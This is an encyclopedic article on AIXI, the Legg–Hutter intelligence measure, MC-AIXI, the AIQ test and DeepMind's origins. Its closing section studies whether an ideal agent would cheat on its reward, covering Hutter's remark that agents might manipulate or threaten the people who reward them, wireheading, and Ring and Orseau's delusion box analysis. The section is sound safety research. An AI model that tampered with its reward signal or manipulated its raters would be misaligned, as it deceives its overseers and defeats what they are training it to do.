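# Universal artificial intelligence: AIXI, the Legg–Hutter intelligence measure and the safety theory built on them

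## Hutter's definition of an ideal agent, 2000 to 2007

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would behave in a world it knows nothing about beforehand. The German computer scientist Marcus Hutter began developing it in 2000. Its central concept is AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every world a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it defines an ideal agent precisely enough for people to prove theorems about it and compare real systems with it. Hutter's student Shane Legg later derived a measure of machine intelligence from it, and other researchers used it to ask whether a perfect reward-maximiser would cheat to get its reward.

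Hutter came to the subject from physics and industry. *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* lists a doctorate in physics from LMU Munich and degrees in informatics from TU Munich. According to a Lifeboat Foundation biography, he worked as a software developer and project leader at BrainLAB from 1996 to 2000. His first report on the theory, 62 pages long, came out in the spring of 2000. It listed a Munich street address but no institution. That same year he joined Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, where he wrote most of the follow-up work. After six years he moved to the Australian National University in Canberra. He has been at DeepMind in London since 2019.

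### Acting when nobody knows the odds

Two older theories each solve half of Hutter's problem. Decision theory gives a rule for acting well when the odds are known. In backgammon, for example, players know the odds of the dice, so the best move can be calculated, even if the calculation is long. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published a theory for predicting the next item in a sequence without knowing the odds. But his theory only covers cases where the predictor doesn't affect what happens next, as in weather forecasting.

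A poker player or a driver has to act without knowing the odds. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, proposed a direct way to choose actions in such cases, which is to take the formula from decision theory and replace the unknown true probabilities with Solomonoff's.

Hutter ignored limits on computing power so that he could focus on defining the problem. With unlimited computation, perfect chess would be trivial because a program could search every line to the end, but driving a car would still not be trivial because nobody has written down exactly what the problem is. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a survey that appeared in a book in 2007, Hutter (2003) offered AIXI as the missing problem statement.

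The agent interacts with its environment in a loop. In each cycle *k*, it sends an action and receives an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over its horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards it counts. Rewards can be sparse. In chess, for example, the agent could receive +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at every other moment.

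Most methods of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, assume that the next percept depends only on some current state. Hutter let it depend on the entire history, so strictly speaking no situation ever occurs twice. He also made the reward come from outside the agent, because the environment will eventually be people, and people want to dictate what counts as good. (He noted in passing that a clever enough agent might manipulate them.)

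An agent that knew the true probabilities of its environment would only have to calculate its best actions. Hutter used this informed agent throughout as the standard for judging AIXI, which starts without knowing those probabilities.

### Simplicity as a starting belief

What should an agent believe before it has seen anything? Solomonoff's answer combines two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts; Ockham's razor favours the simplest. To use both at once, one needs an exact meaning for "simple", and Kolmogorov complexity supplies it. Fix a universal Turing machine *U*, a machine that can run any program. This is the reference machine, in effect a choice of programming language. The complexity of a string *x* is then the length in bits of the shortest program that makes *U* print it:

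$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A string of one million ones has low complexity, because a few words describe it. A typical random string has no description shorter than itself. Changing the reference machine shifts all these values by at most a constant. Hutter treated this as a minor matter, but later critics thought it was important. A serious drawback is that no program can compute *K*. One can only approach it from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs without knowing whether a still shorter one exists.

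Now feed the reference machine random bits by tossing a fair coin. Solomonoff's universal prior for *x*, which Hutter wrote as ξ, is the probability that the output begins with *x*. Any particular program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2 to the power −ℓ, so

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum runs over all the minimal programs whose output starts with *x*. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. No program gets a weight of zero, which satisfies Epicurus, and the short ones dominate, which satisfies Ockham.

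Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this works well for prediction. Suppose an unknown but computable process μ generates a sequence of bits. At each step, the probability that ξ assigns to the next bit differs from the true probability by some amount. The expected sum of the squares of these differences over all time is at most ½ ln 2 · *K*(μ), plus a constant. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this bound is about 347, plus the constant. Since the sum is finite, the differences must shrink to zero. Hutter's own bounds on the resulting prediction errors led him to regard sequence prediction as essentially solved, apart from the computation it requires.

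### The formula

To turn the predictor into an agent, Hutter let the programs read actions as well. A program *q* now stands for a whole environment: it takes in what the agent does and prints observations and rewards. The notation below comes from Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In cycle *k*, with *m* as the last cycle of its life, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

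The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum takes one complete sequence of actions, observations and rewards. The part before cycle *k* has already happened, and the rest is one imagined future. The sum adds up the weights of all programs that would output exactly those observations and rewards in response to those actions. The total measures how plausible that future is.

The square bracket holds the total reward the agent would collect in it, from now until the end.

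To the left of the bracket, sums and maxima alternate. Each maximum picks the agent's best action, and each sum averages over what the environment might return, which the agent doesn't control. They must alternate in time order because the agent will see the reply to each action before choosing the next, and it can plan to use what it learns. Chess programs search in the same alternating pattern, but they use the opponent's best reply where AIXI uses an average. The "arg max" at the front means that AIXI outputs only the first action of the best plan. It then waits for the reply and repeats the whole calculation.

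The agent learns without an explicit learning rule, through the condition under the last sum. This condition removes every program that would have printed something other than what the agent saw, and the others keep their weights. Random environments need no separate treatment, since they are mixtures of deterministic ones. The remaining choices are the reference machine, the sets of possible actions and percepts, and the lifetime *m*.

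### Exploration in a world of two programs

To illustrate the formula, suppose that only two programs fit the history so far, and one is two bits longer than the other. The longer program has a quarter of the shorter one's weight, so their weights are 0.2 and 0.8 when scaled to sum to one. The agent can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 0.6 per step under both programs, while going right gives 0 under the shorter program and 1 under the longer one.

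With a horizon of one step, left is worth 0.6 and right is worth 0.2, so the agent goes left. With a horizon of ten steps, going left throughout yields 6.0. If the agent tries right first, then with probability 0.8 it gets nothing, learns which program it is in, and goes left for the other nine steps, for a total of 5.4. With probability 0.2 it gets 1 and keeps going right, for a total of 10. The average is 0.8 × 5.4 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.32, so the agent tries right. It does so on the first step because going left once before testing right would average only 6.24. The two choices tie at a horizon of six steps, where both are worth 3.6.

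Designers of learning systems usually add a rule or a bonus to make a system try new things, but AIXI has neither. It explores when the information is worth more than the reward given up to get it, because the averages it uses to choose actions already include the value of information. Hutter suggested that most problems of balancing exploration against exploitation vanish once the horizon is long enough or the prior general enough.

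That makes the horizon very important, and Hutter called it the only significant arbitrariness in the model. He found a case in which an infinite horizon goes badly wrong. Suppose an agent can earn *l* days of paid holiday by first working √*l* consecutive days without reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100, which collects a reward of 100. Repeatedly working two days and taking four off would collect about 73. The best moment to stop working comes later in a longer life, so an agent with an infinite horizon works forever and collects nothing.

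Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, avoids this problem but requires someone to choose a time scale. One option Hutter liked was to let the horizon grow with the agent's age, as people of age *k* seldom plan much more than *k* years ahead. He left open whether the choice of horizon matters much if the horizon is very large.

### What Hutter proved and what he expected

In the abstract of the first report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter promises "strong arguments" that the model is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". "Unbiased" here means not tailored to any particular environment. These were arguments rather than a proof. In the 2003 survey, Hutter numbered the main statement like the definitions and theorems around it, but worded it as an expectation: "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal".

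Hutter proved that AIXI's predictions approach the true probabilities in any computable environment, because Solomonoff's bound carries over almost unchanged when the programs also take actions as input. This convergence is guaranteed only along the history that actually occurs. AIXI's formula also averages over futures that follow from actions the agent never takes, and the theorem doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about those.

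The two-program case shows the gap. An agent that always looks just one step ahead goes left every time and receives 0.6. Both programs predict that reward, so their weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2. If the longer program is the true one, the agent receives 0.4 less than it could at every step, yet never makes a wrong prediction. Hutter acknowledged the gap in his December 2000 paper. He was reassured that passive prediction has a similar gap and good error bounds hold there anyway.

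Hutter's own counterexamples show that this offers little reassurance for an agent that acts. In one, which he called HeavenHell, the agent's first action leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever, and the agent can't know in advance which of its two actions does which. For any first action a policy takes, there is an environment in which that action leads to 0 forever. So no policy, including AIXI, can come close to the informed agent in every environment.

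In the other counterexample, OnlyOne, one complicated action gives a reward and all the rest give nothing. Any agent may have to try nearly all of them, so the number of failures can grow like 2 to the power *K*(μ). A passive predictor makes a number of errors proportional to *K*(μ), because each mistake lets it discard about half of the remaining possibilities. For a complexity of 30 bits, the agent could make roughly a billion errors and the predictor about forty. Hutter's defence was that no unbiased agent could do better. That is true, but it also means that the strong guarantees of Solomonoff's theory don't carry over, and at one point in the survey Hutter admitted that "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove".

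Hutter proved weaker theorems instead. AIXI is Pareto optimal: no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, explained why this guarantees little. Many agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with some knowledge of it. Google's driving system, for example, would drive a car better than AIXI, but would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition, and he also proved a somewhat stronger, "balanced" form, under which no other policy can gain a lot in many environments by losing a little in a few.

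A more useful theorem covers agents that average over a restricted class of environments instead of all computable ones. If some policy eventually matches the informed agent's average reward in every environment in the class, the averaging agent does too. No such policy exists for HeavenHell, so the theorem does not apply there, but it does apply to repeated games, prediction, and a large family of environments in which no mistake is permanent.

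Hutter based the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent on a ranking of policies by the reward they can expect under the universal prior, given any history. AIXI ranks first by definition, because it is the policy that maximises this quantity. The ranking therefore supports the claim only for someone who already accepts it as a ranking of intelligence. Hutter saw this, and wrote that a proof that the ranking is reliable would also prove AIXI optimal. He believed it was reliable. He also pointed out that statisticians accept similar reasoning in simpler problems, where they call a method optimal because it maximises expected reward under a sensible prior.

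The central question, how much reward AIXI collects within a finite time, was still open at the end of this period. Hutter's page for his book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), lists it among the core open questions about the agent and offers 100 to 500 euros for bounds on that reward. Seven years after the book, Hutter still wrote only that AIXI was "likely" optimal in stronger senses than those already proven, and later results weakened even some of the proven ones. The abstract of Google DeepMind's *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a textbook Hutter wrote with two colleagues, still describes AIXI as a "theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior".

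### AIXItl, the computable version

AIXI measures efficiency in cycles of interaction and ignores computing time, which has odd results in code-breaking. Given a public key and a message encrypted with it, AIXI finds decryption easy because a very short program can factor the key and then decode the message, even though the factoring might take longer than the universe will last.

Hutter wanted a version that could run. His first idea was to keep the formula but average only over programs of at most *l* bits that finish within *t* steps. The resulting agent is computable, but it is guaranteed only to match agents that search by brute force through all possible futures. Hutter remarked that in chess, a brute-force player with a reasonable time limit is very poor.

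So Hutter designed AIXItl to search through programs that choose actions instead of programs that model the environment. In every cycle, each candidate must print an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn. Because a candidate could win any comparison by printing a huge estimate, Hutter admits only those for which there is a mathematical proof that the estimate never exceeds the program's true expected reward under the universal prior, whatever the history. He describes such a program as one that "never overrates itself".

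1. Write out every string of length *l*<sub>P</sub>, the permitted proof length, and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have one.
2. Throw away programs longer than *l* bits.
3. Run all the survivors on the history so far, for at most *t* steps each. If a program doesn't finish, set its estimate to zero.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate.
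5. Receive the next observation and reward, and go back to step 3.

The first two steps happen only once. Good candidates exist because a program can compute ever better underestimates of the true expected reward, each of which is safe to print. Given enough time and length, some provable programs come arbitrarily close to AIXI's own value. The theorem is that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the three limits. Put loosely, if some program of that size and speed can solve an AI problem and justify its choices, AIXItl solves it too.

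The computation time is about 2<sup>*l*</sup> · *t* per cycle. For programs of 100 bits, the length of a dozen typed characters, that means running around 10<sup>30</sup> programs before every action. Hutter first estimated the setup time at about *l*<sub>P</sub> · 2<sup>*l*<sub>P</sub></sup>, and from December 2000 at *l*<sub>P</sub>² · 2<sup>*l*<sub>P</sub></sup>, because checking one proof takes time proportional to the square of its length. A proof about a program is normally much longer than the program, so for any realistic lifetime the setup takes far longer than all the cycles that follow.

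Hutter listed several limits of AIXItl, starting with the computation it needs. It beats only programs that can justify their actions, and a program might act well and quickly yet take an unreasonable time to justify what it does. Some programs that never overrate themselves have no proof of this, or no proof that is short enough. And because the program AIXItl selects can change from one cycle to the next, a program may have to continue a plan that another program began.

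Hutter conceded that he seemed to have moved the AI problem "just to a different level", but he counted reducing it to "(mere) computational questions" as progress. He thought it would almost certainly be very difficult to remove the factor 2<sup>*l*</sup> without giving up universality. MC-AIXI, the approximation that later learned to play Pac-Man, avoided this difficulty by considering a much narrower class of models.

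## Legg's intelligence measure and the founding of DeepMind, 2005 to 2014

Hutter had ranked policies by their expected reward under the universal prior. Shane Legg turned that ranking into a score for machine intelligence. Legg, a New Zealander, had trained in mathematics and written software, mostly for American AI companies, before he started a doctorate with Hutter at IDSIA in 2003. Legg and Hutter published an early version of the score in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006). They wanted a measure that would work for a monkey or a new learning algorithm, since tests designed for people suit neither.

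### From seventy definitions to one formula

Legg and Hutter began by gathering some 70 informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, many of which they published in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). The psychologist David Wechsler, for example, wrote of acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment, and Robert Sternberg of skill in attaining whatever one wants from life. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they noticed that such definitions nearly always involve an individual in some environment, a goal, and circumstances unfamiliar enough to require learning. They condensed these features into one sentence, which defines intelligence as how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

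They deliberately left specific abilities and efficient use of resources out of this definition. Fifty-two experts had signed a definition that listed abilities such as reasoning and planning, but Legg and Hutter thought that intelligence was the effect of such abilities, and that a machine might achieve the same effect with different ones. Other researchers wanted to include how efficiently a mind uses its resources. Legg and Hutter replied that a rat with human-level problem solving would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

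The formula that expresses their sentence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is one environment from *E*, the set of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The score Υ, which Legg and Hutter called universal intelligence, is the sum of the agent's expected rewards across all environments in *E*, each multiplied by the environment's weight, 2^(−*K*(μ)). An environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits. The formula has no separate term for goals because the rewards in each environment define a goal.

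The cap of 1 on total reward solves the problem of comparing agents that earn their rewards at different times. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 cycles the second is ahead, by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count.

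Discounting would keep the total reward finite, but someone would have to choose a time scale. For example, if each cycle of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, an agent plans only about 20 cycles ahead. Whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter instead let each environment set its own schedule of rewards and required that the rewards never add up to more than 1, which keeps the sum finite without discounting. The weights given to the environments also add up to no more than 1, so Υ always lies between 0 and 1.

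Infinitely many environments can't all count equally, so Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, because they regarded Occam's razor as part of intelligence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test should answer 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. With these weights, an agent that prefers simple explanations does well on average.

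A sensible agent won't always do well. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and hands over each note when the player says "yes". Unknown to the player, saying "yes" in the 13th round means getting shot. A sensible player dies, while a very dim one might survive, which is why Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that averages over many environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting them.

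### Deep Blue and the playground slide

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score. It gets a lot of reward in chess but little in any other environment, and chess has little weight in the measure because it is complex. Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation. The learner takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

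The crude learner does badly in an environment that gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one, because its table doesn't include its own past actions. A longer table fixes this but doesn't help in the playground slide environment.

In cycle *k*, an agent at the bottom of the slide can rest for a reward of 2<sup>−*k*−4</sup> or climb for a reward of 0. Once at the top, it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does. Sliding in cycle *k* earns a reward of 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, sixteen times the reward for resting. An agent that considers only the next reward rests, apart from occasional random climbs, while one that adds up the next two rewards climbs. Over infinitely many cycles, always resting earns a total of 1/16, while climbing at every opportunity earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 1/3.

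AIXI has the highest possible score, since Legg and Hutter built Υ from the quantity that AIXI maximises. They didn't know how high a human would score. Because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, they wondered whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms.

These rankings match intuition, but Legg and Hutter argued for most of them informally. When they wrote that one agent beats another "in general", they assumed that the environments where the other agent wins have little weight, though an environment's weight depends on the reference machine.

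### Hibbard's objection

Legg and Hutter had warned that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) proved that without a restriction of this kind, the score can amount to a test of a single environment.

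His construction works for any environment, including chess. Suppose a machine runs chess when given the one-bit program "1". If a program starts with between one and *n* zeros followed by a 1, the machine never halts. If it starts with *n* + 1 zeros, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary program. The machine can still run every ordinary program, so it is universal. But chess has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, which is less than a thousandth for *n* = 10. Every agent's score is about half its reward at chess, so Deep Blue easily outscores the crude learner.

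Another agent can also outscore AIXI on some reference machines. Hibbard described an environment that contains a table of AIXI's possible behaviour during its first *n* steps. At each of these steps, it gives AIXI no reward and some other agent the maximum. On a reference machine that favours this environment, the other agent can score higher if most of the reward comes early. This doesn't contradict AIXI's top rank, because Hibbard's AIXI uses a different machine from the one that sets the weights. Jan Leike and Hutter later showed that a bad reference machine can also ruin AIXI's own behaviour.

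Hibbard also showed that a measure can't treat all environments alike. He considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and gave equal weight to all those of the same size. Every agent then gets the same score, because nothing in the past helps to predict the future. So a useful measure has to favour predictable environments, and its designer has to choose which ones. Hibbard suggested writing them in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, so that they would resemble the physical world, and setting a minimum and maximum program length.

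He also doubted whether Υ should favour short programs at all. Favouring them makes sense when an agent is looking for an explanation, but in Υ the programs are the environments in which the agent is tested. Longer programs tend to be harder environments, so arguably they should count for more. He conceded that with infinitely many environments the weights must eventually shrink towards zero anyway.

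### MC-AIXI learns to play Pac-Man

Testing how much the reference machine matters in practice requires agents that can run. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues built MC-AIXI, the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. It replaces both the sum over all programs and the search through all futures with methods that need much less computation.

The agent learns with a method called context tree weighting. It encodes its history as a string of bits and predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. One candidate model might use only the last bit, while another uses the last three in some situations and the last ten in others. Each model is a tree, and the method averages over all trees up to a fixed depth, giving more weight to smaller ones. This keeps AIXI's preference for simplicity but gives up nearly all of its generality. The time needed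 to process a new observation grows in proportion to the depth of the trees and doesn't increase as the history gets longer.

The agent plans by sampling possible futures from its model, one at a time, and keeping a running average of the reward that followed each action. As it gathers more samples, it tries promising actions more often but still tries the others occasionally. Within each imagined future, it updates its model as if the observations were real, then undoes the changes. In Pac-Man, a complete search just four steps ahead could involve up to 2<sup>104</sup> combinations of actions, observations and rewards, whereas MC-AIXI used 500 samples per move.

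Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems without telling it the rules of any of them. For eight they measured what it took to get optimal or nearly optimal results, and five of these show the range:

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Samples per move | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
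| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

Extended Tiger is similar to the playground slide but harder. The agent sits facing two doors, with a tiger behind one and gold behind the other. It can hear where the tiger is only while seated, but must stand up to open a door. MC-AIXI earned an average of 3.97 per cycle. When Veness and colleagues replaced its planner with one that compares only the immediate actions and plays randomly after that, the average fell to −0.97. The simpler planner did about as well on most of the other problems, and they attributed this to their modest choice of problems.

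MC-AIXI matched or beat two rival learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on the problems used to compare them. But half a million cycles is a lot of experience for learning to beat a tic-tac-toe opponent that moves at random.

Pac-Man was the largest test, with about 10<sup>60</sup> possible states. The agent could sense only the walls next to it, any ghosts or food in its direct line of sight, and the smell of nearby food. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

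Veness and colleagues named two main limitations of MC-AIXI. It does poorly when short stretches of recent history don't predict what comes next, and they thought it unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound. AIXI explores without a separate rule for doing so, but MC-AIXI can't plan far enough ahead to account for the benefit of exploring, so they had to make it take random actions while it learned.

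### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg presented a practical version of Υ in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco about advanced AI. He argued that a computer could measure something like intelligence by running an agent through more than 1,000 environments. He called this measure the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, and said he had done much of the work in the previous week.

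Legg said he trusted his choice of environments because different subsets produced roughly similar results, and because a person who tried some of them found a mixture of easy, very challenging and incomprehensible ones. He didn't specify the full set, and said that doing so would take a 50-page paper. An audience member wrote afterwards that the test might become dangerous if someone used it to breed ever more intelligent programs automatically.

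Legg and Veness (2011) published a working version of the test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Its environments are random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. Random sampling gives shorter programs more weight, because each extra symbol makes a particular program less likely to be drawn. The estimate is therefore the average reward over the sampled programs, and there is no need to compute Kolmogorov complexity.

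In each cycle the test writes the agent's recent actions on an input tape and runs the program for up to 1,000 steps. The first symbol the program prints becomes the reward, scaled to between −100 and +100, and the next becomes the observation. About 90% of the programs finish within the limit. The test runs each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average. Nobody can tell beforehand whether a random program will stay within the cap of 1 on total reward, so Legg and Veness dropped the cap and used episodes of fixed length.

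They ran 10,000 samples per test for every agent except MC-AIXI, which was too slow. In episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the expected order. The random agent scored lowest, followed by Freq, which tracks only the average reward of each action, and then by three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action. Of these, the simple Q(0) scored lowest, Q(λ) came next, and HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate, scored highest. MC-AIXI came first overall. In shorter episodes the other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead. Its complex model of the world seemed slow to learn, and early attempts to make it score as well in short episodes failed.

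Legg and Veness offered these results as a reply to Hibbard. They accepted that bad reference machines exist, but believed that a simple, natural one would give sensible scores. BF was the first and only machine they tried, and its scores seemed sensible. Changing the number of symbols on the tape or the order of reward and observation made no qualitative difference. They called this one data point, and it is a fairly weak one, since they judged the test by whether it agreed with what they already believed about a handful of agents. MC-AIXI's drop also shows that the length of an episode can decide which agent ranks first. Legg and Hutter had introduced the cap on rewards to avoid having to choose a length.

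It remains unclear how people would do. Other researchers ran a related test with small environments of three to nine states, and humans did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspected that those environments had random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people.

### From the thesis to DeepMind

Legg defended his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in June 2008, with Hutter as his advisor and Schmidhuber as co-advisor (USI, 2008). The thesis covered AIXI, the intelligence measure and the limits of computable agents, and ended with the wider implications of superintelligence (Legg, 2008). Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. The thesis won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an organisation concerned with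 the risks of such machines.

Legg then took a research post at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where in 2009 he met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer who had come to the university to study neuroscience. That October Legg gave a public lecture, listed by The Lecture List as *Machine super intelligence*. He covered Solomonoff's theory, AIXI and MC-AIXI, then discussed what the brain could teach AI researchers, and ended by asking whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea.

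Hassabis also spoke at the 2010 summit. The journalist Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article based largely on anonymous sources, wrote that Hassabis's real aim was to get a minute with the investor Peter Thiel, who funded the conference. According to *Book Review*, an essay about Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in November 2010. According to Hodson, Thiel provided £1.4 million of the £2 million they raised, and Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014. Legg had already listed DeepMind as his affiliation in the AIQ paper.

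The theory's influence is clearest in the founders' goals. According to McDowell (2026), Hassabis said the business plan had been to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. This plan assumes, as Υ does, that intelligence is a single general ability. In a Q&A about AI risk, Legg (2011) described one milestone as a machine that could learn to play a very wide range of games from a stream of perceptions. This is close to his definition of intelligence, with games as the environments.

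DeepMind's methods came mostly from outside Hutter's work. In his talk at the summit, Hassabis proposed learning from how the brain processes information. The company's researchers then combined reinforcement learning with neural networks, and by 2013 they had a system that learned Atari games from screen pixels, a kind of input that MC-AIXI couldn't handle. DeepMind's use of reinforcement learning isn't evidence of Hutter's influence, since Legg and Hutter had described their setup as widely used and not new. AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016, searched by sampling, as MC-AIXI does, but Veness and colleagues had adapted MC-AIXI's search from a method already popular in computer Go.

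DeepMind also hired people who had worked on the theory. Veness and David Silver, who had both worked on the MC-AIXI paper, joined the company, and Silver led the work on AlphaGo. Hutter joined later, as did Laurent Orseau and Tom Everitt, who had used AIXI to study whether agents would cheat to get their rewards. Legg spent much of his time recruiting and led the company's AI safety work. In 2023 he signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority.

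Hassabis now defines artificial general intelligence, DeepMind's goal, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, because the brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. This definition differs from Υ, which Legg and Hutter designed to avoid using humans as the standard.

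## Would an ideal agent cheat on its reward? The debate from 2007 to 2026

The people who reward AIXI intend the reward to stand for something, such as games won, but AIXI is defined to maximize expected reward, whatever the reward stands for. In his 2007 survey, Hutter gave this problem one paragraph. He wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents may raise their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening the people who reward them. He thought any intelligence above the human level would be capable of this, so he didn't count it against AIXI in particular. With nobody to manipulate, AIXI might hack directly into its reward signal, but Hutter expected it not to, because hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compared this to the way most people avoid hard drugs.

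This argument depends on how survival affects total reward, because AIXI's formula adds up rewards and has no separate term for staying alive. Suppose honest work gives a robot a reward of 0.5 per step for 1,000 steps, while hacking its reward signal gives it 1 per step but makes it neglect its batteries. If the hacked robot lasts 400 steps, it collects 400 instead of 500, and Hutter is right. If it lasts 600, hacking yields more reward. But the robot could also hack the signal and keep charging its batteries, since surviving longer would bring it more reward.

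The range of the rewards matters too. If death means a reward of 0 from then on, an agent whose rewards run from −1 to 0 does best by dying immediately. So Hutter's argument covers only hacks from which the agent would gain less reward than it would lose by dying sooner.

Researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading, after an experiment in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

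### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, put the problem into Hutter's framework. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a short program for the box to run. The box applies the program to whatever the world sends and passes the result to the agent. At first it passes everything on unchanged. The agent doesn't know beforehand that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assumed that it had explored enough to consider the box's existence likely.

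They compared four agents that plan in the same way as AIXI but value different things:

| Agent | What it values | How it could use the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation | Replace every reward with 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved, the sooner the better | Print those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Print something predictable |
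| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can by some distant step | None that helps for long |

The reward-seeking agent uses the box because no honest policy can beat a constant reward of 1. For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of success. If honest work would take 20 steps and the box could produce a convincing sequence of observations in 5, the agent should expect more value from the box even if it gives the box only a 1 in 32,768 chance of working. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it can predict a constant signal without the errors it would make in a complicated world.

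The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself. It can learn from the box that the box exists, but it has to look at the real world to rule out more environments. Ring and Orseau argued that the best such agent won't use the box consistently, which allows for occasional use. They made this argument for a version that already knows its environment and expected the learning version to behave similarly.

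Ring and Orseau showed that a reward-seeking agent will use the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is the average reward it expects without using the box. For *r* = 0.7 this threshold is 77%. The agent may use the box at lower probabilities too, because the bound allows for the case where honest work earns the maximum reward if there is no box and a failed attempt to use one earns nothing.

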